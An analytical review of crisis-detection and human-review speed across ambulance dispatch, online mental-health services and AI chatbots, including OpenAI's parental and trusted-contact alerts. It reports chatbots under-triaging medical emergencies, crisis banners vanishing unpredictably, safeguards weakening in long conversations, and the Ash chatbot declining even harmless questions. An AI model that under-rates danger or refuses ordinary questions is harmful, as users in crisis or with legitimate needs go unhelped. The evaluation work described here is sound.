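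Acting on every alert would have identified 54 more arrests across the two groups. It would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 patients who had no arrest and had originally received a lesser response, or about 28 for each additional arrest found. This would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%. Given how fast survival falls, a city might reasonably decide that the extra responses are worthwhile. It would then have to take the decision away from the dispatcher, or at least send an ambulance by default unless the dispatcher objects.

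In the group with alerts, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests, but they recognised about 90 others without starting CPR instructions. Some of the callers in those 90 cases couldn't reach the patient, and others worked in health care and may not have needed help. Still, a perfect detector would not have changed most of the cases in which callers got no instructions. The trial's outcomes did not include survival.

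Later in 2021, a Swedish study by Byrsell, Claesson and colleagues, *Machine learning can support dispatchers to better and faster recognize out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls*, again found that software recognized cardiac arrest faster than dispatchers did. But the researchers ran the software on recorded calls, so they couldn't test the step between the alert and the dispatcher's decision, which is the step that failed in Copenhagen.

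### What a chatbot company could copy

Alerts could still be useful for chatbots despite the Copenhagen result. In that trial, a dispatcher was already on the line and would have recognised most of the arrests 20 seconds later without an alert. Nobody reads the chatbot conversation until an alert arrives, so without one there may be no human response at all. The trial is more relevant once a reviewer has opened the case. A high score on the screen may not make the reviewer decide faster, and a company should measure whether it does before counting on the time saved.

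Chatbots can also act provisionally, as dispatchers do, and this works well as long as the action is easy to reverse. A dispatcher can send an ambulance early because it can turn round. In the invented case, the chatbot could immediately ask whether the user has already been hurt, show the local emergency number, and change course if the answer shows that the alarm was false. A notice to the user's sister is different because it can't be undone once she has read it. That is a good reason for a person to check the notice first, but not for delaying everything else until the check is finished.

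Setting deadlines by category would also suit a review queue. England's ambulance targets range from an average of seven minutes for the most urgent calls to up to three hours for the least urgent, whereas OpenAI has a single target of under an hour for its trusted contact feature. As Category 2 shows, separate deadlines help only if the top category stays small and the company has enough staff to meet them.

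If a clinician takes too long with a Category 2 call, it goes back to the queue for an ambulance, so the patient gets the stronger response by default. This may be the most useful feature for chatbot companies to copy, because a flag that no reviewer opens has no effect unless the company has chosen a default for it. Reassessment should be easier for chatbots, since rescoring a conversation at each new message takes less effort than phoning a patient back.

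Much of the rest depends on things a chatbot company lacks. Dispatchers usually know where the patient is or can quickly find out. Their callers have asked for help, and in Copenhagen about nine in ten were at the patient's side, where they could follow instructions. The person typing to a chatbot is often the one in danger. They can't give themselves CPR, and they may be alone and may not want to be found.

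The company also has no ambulance crew, so a reviewer who decides that a user needs an ambulance has to phone an outside dispatcher and wait in another queue. If the user in the invented case had already been hurt and lived in England, an ambulance sent under Category 2 would take another half an hour on average and arrive more than an hour after the message. If the chatbot's first reply persuaded the user to call 999 immediately, the same ambulance would arrive about seven minutes before the reviewer decided.

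## Before-and-after studies of software that sorts messages for human reviewers

Alerts saved no time in the Copenhagen trial because a dispatcher was already listening to every call. Software that moves urgent messages to the front of the queue can save much more time where messages sit unread for hours. Waiting times fell sharply after a telehealth company, a youth forum and a crisis text line introduced such software.

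### A ten-minute timer

Cerebral, an American company, provides mental health care online. Its patients write to their care teams about appointments and prescriptions, and sometimes about a crisis. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes Crisis Message Detector 1, a program that searched each patient message for 275 words and phrases common in crises. A statistical model then scored the messages that contained at least one. The program posted the high-scoring messages to a Slack channel, where a crisis specialist marked each alert as appropriate or inappropriate.

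Of the 102,471 messages patients sent in October 2022, 557 (about one in 184) counted as crises, a category that covered suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and ambiguous messages such as "I need help". The daily median time between a patient sending a message and the specialist marking it ranged from 8 to 13 minutes. According to an internal company analysis, responses had previously taken over nine hours on average.

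Nearly all of the remaining delay came before a specialist could see the message. The median time from message to alert was 8 to 11 minutes, and the specialist then took a minute or less. The program ran once every ten minutes, so a message waited five minutes on average for the next run. The other three to six minutes must have come from elsewhere in the system, perhaps from retrieving and scoring the messages.

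Shortening this delay would have cost little compared with hiring staff. If the Houston survivors had each written to Cerebral when they decided to attempt suicide, about 32% would have made the attempt within ten minutes, before a specialist had read the message. That share would have been about 5% if the program had scored messages instantly and the specialist had taken a minute. Both figures again assume that the survivors' intervals between decision and attempt were spread evenly within each reported range.

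The specialists' speed also reflects a light workload. The reported accuracy implies about 820 alerts in the month, or 27 a day, so the specialists rarely had a queue. A team receiving 60 alerts an hour might not respond as quickly. Response time was also measured only until a specialist pressed a button, which shows that someone had read the message but not that anyone had contacted the patient.

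The nine-hour baseline is weak. It is an average, while the later figures are medians, and a few very long waits can raise an average a lot. If six in ten messages were answered in half an hour and the rest waited 23 hours, the average would be 9.5 hours and the median only half an hour. The baseline may also include routine messages. Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) puts the baseline at ten hours and notes that Swaminathan led data science at Cerebral. Review probably became much faster, but the size of the speedup can't be calculated from these numbers.

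The program's sensitivity was 97.5% and its positive predictive value 66%, after clinicians and managers had agreed to treat a missed crisis as 20 times worse than a false alarm. But the researchers learned of a missed crisis only if another employee noticed it and told a specialist. They assumed that every other unflagged message was harmless, so the true sensitivity may be lower. They also list 28 crises among the messages that the word search discarded, but only four in their review of errors. If 28 is correct, sensitivity was about 93%. The 8-to-13-minute figure excludes patients whose messages the program missed, who still depended on the old, slower route.

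### Faster software or more moderators

ReachOut, an Australian mental health service, runs an online forum for people aged 14 to 25. Staff and young volunteers moderate it. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) describes software that the researchers added to the forum. The software labelled each new message green, amber, red or crisis, and a sidebar listed the amber, red and crisis messages that no moderator had answered. Moderators could leave green messages to other forum members, and needed to answer amber ones only if nobody else did.

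The researchers compared a four-year period before the launch, almost four months when moderators had the software but no guidance, and a period of almost eleven months after a training session. They also ran the software on messages from before the launch, so a change in what counted as a crisis can't explain the results.

| Label | Median reply time before launch | After launch | After training | Share answered before launch | After training |
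|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 2 h 23 min | 47 min | 29 min | 81% | 82% |
| Red | 2 h 10 min | 42 min | 26 min | 76% | 80% |
| Amber | 2 h 9 min | 33 min | 30 min | 65% | 77% |
| Green | 38 min | 22 min | 33 min | 34% | 44% |

The 77% figure for amber messages comes from the study's counts of 5,322 replies to 6,955 messages. Milne and colleagues report a fall to 60.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of messages from the first period.

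New volunteers joined the forum at about the time of the training, which makes the last improvement hard to interpret. The number of moderators online was the strongest predictor of reply speed at every level. The first and larger improvement came before the volunteers arrived, but that period had only 37 crisis messages, 30 of which received a reply. After the researchers adjusted for how busy the forum was, the difference in crisis reply times between the first two periods narrowly missed their strict threshold for statistical significance. They report in their abstract that the software did not contribute significantly to faster crisis replies, but they report in their results that the change of period did.

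Extra moderators alone should have sped up replies to all kinds of message, including green ones, which the software gave no priority. Between the first and last periods, the median reply time fell by 80% for crisis messages but only 12% for green ones, so the sorting probably helped. However, moderators also answered a larger share of green messages after the training and may have reached some of them late, which would have raised the green median. Combining four years into one baseline also hides any improvement that had already begun.

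About 19% of crisis messages never got a moderator's reply, both before and after the forum introduced the software, and the median response times exclude them. Some of those users may have heard from trainee moderators or other forum members, whose replies the study did not count. Some messages labelled "crisis" were not real crises. In a test against human labels, the software's score for separating "crisis" and "red" messages from the rest was equivalent to finding 60% of them and getting 60% of its urgent labels right.

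On the ReachOut forum, the software labelled messages immediately, but the median reply to a crisis message took 29 minutes. The forum needed moderators online when the messages arrived. Unlike Cerebral, it would have gained little from faster software.

### A text line's quickest quarter of an hour

Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, ranks waiting texters by severity so that those at high risk go to the front of the queue. Swaminathan and colleagues report that a machine-learning model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3, and the 75th percentile from 35 minutes to 11. A quarter of high-risk texters therefore still waited longer than 11 minutes.

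Sources differ on how the charity sorted messages before it used a trained model. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster* (2016) describes counsellors reading through messages to choose whom to help first. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* describes the first system as a list of 50 words, such as "die" and "suicide", that moved a conversation to the front of the queue. The list produced a false alarm whenever someone wrote that they were not suicidal. On more than 45,000 new conversations, a trained model gave 52% fewer false alarms and missed 13% fewer people at imminent risk. The eight-minute baseline is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model replaced human sorting, the word list or no sorting at all.

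The Chronicle of Philanthropy also reports shorter waits for the other texters, which reordering the queue can't produce by itself. Perhaps counsellors saved time by no longer sorting messages themselves, or perhaps the charity had recruited more counsellors. Either change would also have shortened waits for high-risk texters, so the ranking may explain only part of the fall from eight minutes to three.

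Crisis Text Line makes stronger claims about sudden surges. Its own report, *Everybody Hurts 2020* (2020), gives an average wait of 39 seconds for high-risk texters around the 2016 US election, when volume was four times normal for 48 hours. Its *Data Philosophy* (2019) says it answered 93% of high-risk texters within five minutes during five surges in 2019. These numbers are plausible for a small priority group. But the charity also used software to predict surges and call in volunteers early, and its *Detecting Crisis* describes hundreds of volunteers joining to respond to a surge in December 2017. Results from surges with extra volunteers can't show how the ranking would have performed with the usual number.

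The charity's general claim that it answers 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes can't apply to the same period and group as a 75th-percentile wait of 11 minutes. Either performance improved later or the definition of high risk changed. The charity also reports that the model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. If the 94% covers only people the model flagged, about 81% of those at severe risk were both flagged and answered within five minutes. Some of the people the model missed will also have received a quick answer by chance.

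### Bigger inboxes and language models

In March 2023 a much larger health service, the Southern California Permanente Medical Group, introduced a program to sort patients' messages by topic and urgency. The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top* reports that the time before clinicians read the most serious messages fell from 22 hours to 5. The evaluation covered more than 3 million messages, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*, but the group had also set up a central team of clinicians to answer them, which makes the software's effect hard to separate from the team's. Five hours is still far too long for someone with chest pain or signs of a stroke.

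A comparison group helps separate the software's effect from the effect of new staff, and one study of messages to clinics had one. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Natural language processing (NLP) model sped up patient message management*, Anderson and colleagues compared staff who received automatic labels with staff who did not. Staff with labels handled new messages and finished the conversations sooner. This is better evidence that sorting itself saves time, though four of the five labels were for matters such as refills and forms.

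Supportiv runs anonymous group chats with a trained moderator present throughout. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026) analysed 169,181 chats from 2024. A small language model, trained on the company's own chats, alerted the moderator to possible suicidal thoughts. Among users whom moderators judged to be actively suicidal, the alert came before the moderator's question about suicide in 81% of cases. Moderators asked the question an average of 71 seconds after the alert.

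Users received crisis resources an average of 245 seconds after the moderator's final assessment question. The standard deviation was 557 seconds, so some users must have waited much longer. Supportiv then moved users from the chat to a page of links to crisis lines and emergency services, where they might have had to wait again. Its total response latency is therefore longer than the 71 seconds, even though a person was there from the start.

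The study has no period without the software, so it can't show whether the alerts made moderators faster. All its authors are current or former employees. They report that the model had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a positive predictive value of 46%, treating the moderators' judgement as correct. But the moderators saw the alerts, which may have influenced their judgement. The study also counted users as correctly cleared when both the model and the moderator missed them.

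In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose language models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and several simpler tools on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 8.2% of the messages described a hazard. No tool or combination of tools reached 80% on both sensitivity (the share of hazardous messages it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless messages it correctly leaves alone).

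Two combinations found enough of the hazards to be useful with human review. One flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages and missed 12 hazards, while the other flagged 878 and missed five. With nearly nine in ten messages moved to the front of the queue, a clinician would still read almost all of them in their original order. The results may not apply to successors of the tested models. The tests also used old messages, so they did not measure reviewers' response times.

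Tests on old messages can also make a program look worse than it is in live use. Before its launch, Cerebral's program wrongly flagged 88% of the harmless messages in a test set. In live use, it wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless messages that passed the word search. The test set included many messages from the days before a known crisis, which were much harder to tell apart from crisis messages. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), a study of language models, recommends testing on consecutive calls as they arrive and estimating the extra weekly reviews before a helpline adopts such a tool. At Cerebral, this would have given a much better forecast of the specialists' workload.

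DIHI, a health innovation institute at Duke University, developed a system that uses large language models to route patients' messages at an endocrine clinic. The system is meant to spare nurses from sorting routine requests, so it provides only indirect evidence about emergencies.

### From faster replies to fewer injuries

None of these studies measured whether faster review prevented suicide attempts or other injuries. Swaminathan and colleagues propose that future work examine hospital admissions and emergency visits. Milne and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure forum members' well-being, and they warn that moderators who trust the sidebar may stop looking for urgent messages elsewhere. The review *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* also found that five studies of software for sorting online posts rarely involved live use in a staffed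 service or confirmed what happened to people afterwards.

Supportiv came closest to measuring an outcome. A language model scored the emotions in users' messages, and signs of depression fell during chats by 26% among people with passive suicidal thoughts and by 29% among users who had not mentioned suicide. These figures cover the whole chat service rather than the alerts, and they exclude actively suicidal users, for whom a fast response matters most.

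A randomised trial of whether faster review prevents suicide attempts would need many patients. Suppose 1% of patients who send a crisis message would attempt suicide within a day, and faster review would halve that. The trial would need about 9,300 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Cerebral received 557 crisis messages in a month, so recruitment would take about 17 months even if each message came from a different patient.

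A large chatbot company could recruit that many people in two days, given the earlier estimate of 36,000 urgent cases a week. It could randomly assign each case to one of two reasonable ways of ordering the queue, so that no one would deliberately be left without review. Finding out who later attempted suicide would be harder. The company would need users' permission to contact them again or check their medical records, and the people who refused or never replied might be those at greatest risk.

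## Tests of what chatbots detect and say without a human

The user in the invented case would read about 19 chatbot replies before a reviewer reached a decision. Most tests of such replies use invented users and measure either the model's text or the crisis alerts that appear beside it. One large audit used real conversations.

### Recognising danger and asking about it

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors, in 90 simulated conversations. Other language models played the users, who ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk and from open to evasive. Three clinicians rated each conversation on the five questions of a scoring guide called VERA-MH, giving 270 ratings per question.

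In 4 of the 270 ratings (1.5%), a clinician found that the chatbot had failed to respond to signs of risk. But in 144 (53%), the clinician faulted it for not finding out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe at that moment, and in 41 (15%) for not naming a 24-hour crisis service. Some of the simulated users were at no risk, so the failure rates for those at risk were somewhat higher.

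A direct question would help the reviewer as well as the user, because the answer would probably be in the transcript long before the reviewer opened it.

The study mainly tested whether a language model could do the clinicians' rating. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and GPT-4o agreed with their consensus at 0.81. Still, the four models tested as judges caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians considered potentially harmful, so a company that relied on one of them would miss some of it. All ten authors work at Spring Health, a mental health company that also employed the clinicians. The clinicians found the simulated users' writing style only somewhat realistic.

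### An alert that disappeared

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with written cases. Fourteen cases described suicidal thoughts, and the researchers ran each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race or sex. A "Help is available" banner linking to the 988 Lifeline appeared for four of these cases, but never in 160 attempts with the other ten.

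One vignette described a 27-year-old who had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 variants that gave only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal lab results, which have no bearing on the danger, though all 32 replies advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that the banner was less likely to appear when the danger was greater. It appeared for one of the six vignettes in which an actively suicidal patient had a method in mind, compared with three of the other eight. A gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 40% of the time, so the evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence that the banner appeared inconsistently.

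The study became better known for its result on medical emergencies. In 33 of 64 responses (52%), ChatGPT Health advised waiting a day or two when the patient needed to go to hospital immediately. But these 64 responses came from just four vignettes about two conditions. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned an asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In another 128 responses about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and tears in the main artery, ChatGPT Health never advised waiting.

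In the test, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these restrictions affected the results. In their own asthma test case, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of 25 attempts when choosing a letter and in all 25 when answering freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

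The effect reversed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the four original emergency vignettes through six models released at about the same time as GPT-5.2 or later. The models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format and 50% in free text. In every free-text error, the model advised same-day rather than immediate care. Many free-text answers also asked patients to check something and seek help faster depending on the result, which a single-message test can't score. The 52% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot would fail a real patient, but same-day care can still be too late in a worsening asthma attack. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health or its crisis banner.

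Newer models still make this kind of error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These models also have successors, but they are much closer to the models in use today.

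### Risk between the extremes

A review queue depends on software that can rank people by risk, which is harder than noticing distress. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a test in which McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 100 times each. Clinicians had graded the questions by risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined to answer the very-high-risk ones. Between those extremes, their responses did not reliably distinguish one level of risk from the next.

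*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three later OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) and with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

| Clinicians' grade of the question | Answered directly by the GPT-5 models | Answered directly by Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 5% |
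| Low | 89–93% | 27% |
| Medium | 62–69% | 18% |
| High | 34–79% | 0% |
| Very high | 0–14% | 0.2% |

The later OpenAI models became more cautious as the risk rose, but they differed widely in how often they answered high-risk questions directly. GPT-5 did so for 34% of them, GPT-5.1 for 79% and GPT-5.2 for 56%. A company that had set its escalation rules around one version would have had to recheck them after each update.

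Ash's low rates of direct answers make it look safer than it is, because a direct answer is often the right one. For example, one medium-risk question came from a person having suicidal thoughts who asked for advice. Ash also avoided direct answers to nearly all the questions that clinicians considered harmless, so its caution does little to help a reviewer identify who is in danger.

Chatbots have had similar trouble with whole cases. In a study of veterans by Lauderdale and colleagues, described in the same review, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute ones. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, so its recommendations would be useless for triage. In *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026), ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

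Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a benchmark of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since replaced by newer versions. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models did fairly well when the risk was explicit, but almost all had difficulty when it was subtle. Leading AI companies also pay Mpathic, the company behind the benchmark, for advice on improving their models.

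### What changes in a longer conversation

In July 2025, 43 American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b for the study *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025). OLMo-2-32b is an openly published research model from April 2025 and has since had a successor. The participants disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, and annotated each reply before continuing.

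Sentio University's *New Sentio Research* (2026) reports that the model invited the client to keep talking in only 14% of the 829 replies, and was about one-sixth as likely to do so after the seventh disclosure as after the first. It named a specific source of help in 41% of replies. However, it nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone, and it acknowledged the risk more often as the client made more disclosures.

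Each turn made the conversation longer and also added a risk factor, so the study can't show which made the invitations rarer. Most of the disclosures were about the client's history, and a therapist might not give a crisis number after every one, so the 41% isn't a failure rate for emergencies. But a chatbot that stops inviting conversation is a problem when a reviewer can't join for half an hour, since the user may leave before then.

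Mpathic's co-founder told Axios that the quality of advice tends to decline in long conversations. OpenAI had acknowledged in its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

Stamatis and colleagues repeated two published conversations, of 9 and 11 turns, in which a user tried to get harmful information from a chatbot by changing the stated reason for asking. GPT-4o and the three GPT-5 models responded safely at least 98.9% of the time. Developers may have trained the later models on these or similar scripts. Even so, chatbots seem to keep refusing harmful requests over ten turns more easily than they keep up a supportive conversation.

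None of these test conversations ran beyond 20 turns, while Therabot's users sent 260 messages on average over the weeks of the trial. Most of the tests also examined a model rather than an app. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports a September 2026 audit of 17 much newer models from eight companies. The researchers connected to the models directly, without the hidden instructions that a company normally adds. An app built on the same model may behave differently, especially if it has its own classifier and crisis banner.

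### Twenty thousand real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 conversations that Ash users had agreed to share, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model read each one four times and flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's own classifier had caught 456 of these. Psychologists read the remaining 344 and found real signs of risk in 80.

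In 77 of those 80 conversations, Ash had provided crisis resources in its own reply even though the classifier had missed the risk. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. Every suicidal user the researchers identified had therefore received crisis resources, and the overall failure rate was 3 in 800, or 0.38%.

They contrast this with Ash's results on test prompts about suicide and self-harm, where it failed up to 11% of the time. But the 11% is the share of McBain's questions that Ash answered directly, including harmless questions, while the 0.38% is the share of flagged conversations in which a user at risk got no crisis resources. The test also ran Ash's model without the classifier that protects real users. The comparison shows that results on test prompts can be a poor predictor of failures in real use, but it can't measure how much safer real use is.

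The real failure rate could also be higher than 0.38%, which Stamatis and colleagues call a lower bound. No psychologist read the 19,200 conversations that the language model had not flagged, and the rule for flagging was stricter for the December conversations. The researchers counted a conversation as a success if crisis resources appeared anywhere in it, so the audit doesn't show how long users waited for them.

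The 80 risky conversations that the classifier missed matter more for human review than the three without crisis resources. Even if all 456 of its alerts were correct, the classifier caught only 85% of the risky conversations among the 800. If a company's reviewers saw only what such a classifier flagged, they would never see the conversations it missed. The chatbot's model has an advantage over the classifier because it can use the whole conversation. One user explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, then wrote only in that code. The classifier missed the coded messages, but Ash recognised them and gave crisis resources.

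### The staff behind Therabot

In the 2025 trial of Therabot, Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults the chatbot and put 104 on a waiting list. Therabot ran on versions of Falcon and Llama 2, open models that are now several generations old. Staff intervened 15 times for safety, including in response to suicidal thoughts, or about once for every 1,800 messages from users. Staff also made 13 corrections to replies such as medical advice.

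Accounts differ on when staff in the Therabot trial read the messages. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that a person reviewed every reply before Therabot sent it. But Nick Jacobson, who led Therabot's development, describes monitoring every message in near real time (Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*). Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that staff contacted participants to correct inappropriate replies, which would have been unnecessary if someone had stopped those replies first. The trial therefore almost certainly used asynchronous review, though it was fast.

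When Therabot's software detected a crisis, a button for calling 911 or 988 or texting Crisis Text Line began to flash. Therabot kept responding while the system paged the staff, who called or texted the user. Jacobson wanted the conversation to continue even if the user refused other help. This arrangement gave the user an immediate response and left people to decide on further action.

Jacobson describes the speed only as "near real time". The trial had no group using Therabot without supervision, so it can't show whether the 15 interventions prevented any harm. Its participants had also agreed to be in a study and could expect a call. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot in another group, which excluded people with suicidal thoughts and had even less to test. Eight per cent of its participants set off an alert. Clinicians promptly reviewed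 every alert, and no participant needed a phone call.

Therabot's users spent an average of 6.18 hours with it over four weeks, so about one of them was chatting at any given moment. With one person on duty at all times, staff could just about have followed every conversation live. A service with a million equally active users would need about 9,200 people on duty, including at night, since Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) notes that use rose at times such as the middle of the night.

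### How much time an automated check adds

Software can check a conversation much faster than a person can, but the delay depends on when the check runs. Ash runs two checks in sequence, alongside the conversation. A fast classifier compares each message with examples of risky language and flags any that might be relevant. A slower language model then removes false alarms from the flagged messages. If it confirms the risk, the system shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

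The times below are illustrative. They assume that the fast check takes 0.05 seconds, the slow check takes 2 seconds, and a reply begins to appear after 1 second and is complete after 9 seconds.

| When the check runs | Delay for the user | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| On the message, before the reply starts | 0.05 seconds for most messages, 2.05 for flagged ones | The whole reply |
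| On the message, while the chatbot replies | None, and a banner appears after about 2 seconds | The rest of the reply and all later ones |
| On the finished reply, before the user sees it | 10 seconds, because the first words appear after 11 seconds instead of 1 | A harmful or inadequate reply |
| After the conversation has ended | None | Only what happens afterwards |

The last row describes Sona, whose classifier ran only after the chat ended. Cerebral's program, which ran every ten minutes, falls between the last two rows. The other checks delay the user by seconds, compared with a 30-minute wait for a reviewer in the invented case. A company could therefore reasonably hold a reply for two seconds whenever the fast check flags a message.

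A second check reduces false alarms but can't catch emergencies the first one missed. If the fast first check catches 95% of emergencies and the slower second check confirms 90% of those, together they catch about 86%. If the chatbot showed a crisis number after the first check and used the second only to decide whether to alert a reviewer, users whose emergencies the second check missed would still see the number.

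The tests support automatically showing a crisis number when someone openly says they are suicidal, because recent models rarely miss explicit statements and showing the number by mistake does little harm. A fixed rule should trigger it, since the ChatGPT Health banner disappeared when a message included normal laboratory results. The evidence does not support using software to decide that someone who only hints at suicide, or whose risk seems moderate, can safely wait. Chatbots have graded those cases badly, and a classifier trained on real conversations missed at least 15% of the risky conversations that another model and the psychologists found.

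## How fast chatbot companies' human review has been in practice

OpenAI aims to have a person review each safety notice in under an hour. When testers posed as teenagers, a few alerts reached their "parents" in under an hour and others arrived hours or days later, but most of the conversations produced no alert. Lawsuits and police reports describe a handful of real cases, usually from only one side's perspective.

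### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide that spring, sued the company. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive alerts about dangerous conversations. Hembree describes the process at launch in *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*. Messages about suicide or self-harm went to human reviewers, who decided whether to notify the parents. Notices would probably arrive hours after the conversation. If the reviewers judged that a child was in danger and couldn't reach the parents, they might call the police. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

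Trusted Contact, the version for adults, followed in May 2026 with the target of under an hour. Staff still review every notice before it goes out, but the company immediately tells the user that it may notify the contact. In the invented case, the user could have written to the sister at 23:41, about half an hour before a reviewer opened the alert. This warning may be the fastest part of the feature, but it helps only if the user is willing to get in touch.

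OpenAI has since set the same target for parents. A representative told Tech Times UK that the company had committed to notifying them in less than an hour (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). The promised delay has shrunk from hours to under one hour in about a year.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how long its reviews take. For Trusted Contact, it wrote only that it strives for under an hour, without giving the share of notices that should meet the target. If reviewers dealt with nine notices in ten after 20 minutes and the tenth after six hours, the average would be 54 minutes, which would appear to meet the target despite the six-hour waits. Reporting the median and the time taken by the slowest tenth would reveal the problem, and England's ambulance services already publish a figure for their slowest tenth of responses.

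The share of emergencies missed matters even more, because average response times leave out missed cases. OpenAI would also need to say whether it measures response time from the user's message or from the flag.

### What outsiders found

Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the parental alerts within weeks of their launch. It found that they often arrived more than 24 hours late, but it didn't state in its announcement how many it tested.

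A year later its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published a much more detailed test, *ChatGPT for Teens*, which the Los Angeles Times covered in Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. The testers created more than a dozen free teen accounts, each linked to a parent's account. They then played four invented teenagers, one who was suicidal, one who self-harmed and two who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and up to an hour for two of the characters. All of them contained explicit disclosures, and none produced an alert.

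The testers did receive alerts on two other accounts. They used those accounts for weeks to ask ChatGPT a long list of questions, both before and after OpenAI launched a new teen mode on 18 August 2026.

| Test | Size | Alerts received |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, autumn 2025 | Not stated | Frequently more than 24 hours late |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, before teen mode | One account, 990 prompts over several weeks | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
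| The same, after teen mode | One account, 450 prompts | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |
| The same, new accounts | More than a dozen accounts, one conversation each of up to an hour | None |

Tech Times UK's headline reported two alerts in 450 prompts. All the prompts came from one account, which received one alert about suicide and self-harm and another about disordered eating. Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, and some of those concerned conditions for which OpenAI had not promised alerts. The headline figure is therefore not a failure rate. If OpenAI means to send one notice per topic rather than one per message, the system may have worked as designed, but a parent who overlooked the first email on a topic would not have received another, however long the conversations went on.

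The delays of three hours and three days are also uncertain. The testers counted from the first serious disclosure, but a later message may have triggered the alert. If so, the review took less time than they reported. The notices did not give the time of the conversation, so the delay is hard to measure and a parent can't tell whether the danger arose ten minutes ago or last night.

The new accounts are stronger evidence of a problem, although OpenAI has a partial answer. While checking a draft of the assessment, the company told the institute that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It later added this to a help page. The representative who spoke to Tech Times UK said the three-hour delay came from checking the parent's identity and did not apply to each alert. OpenAI also objected that much of the testing took place before it had fully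 launched its family controls.

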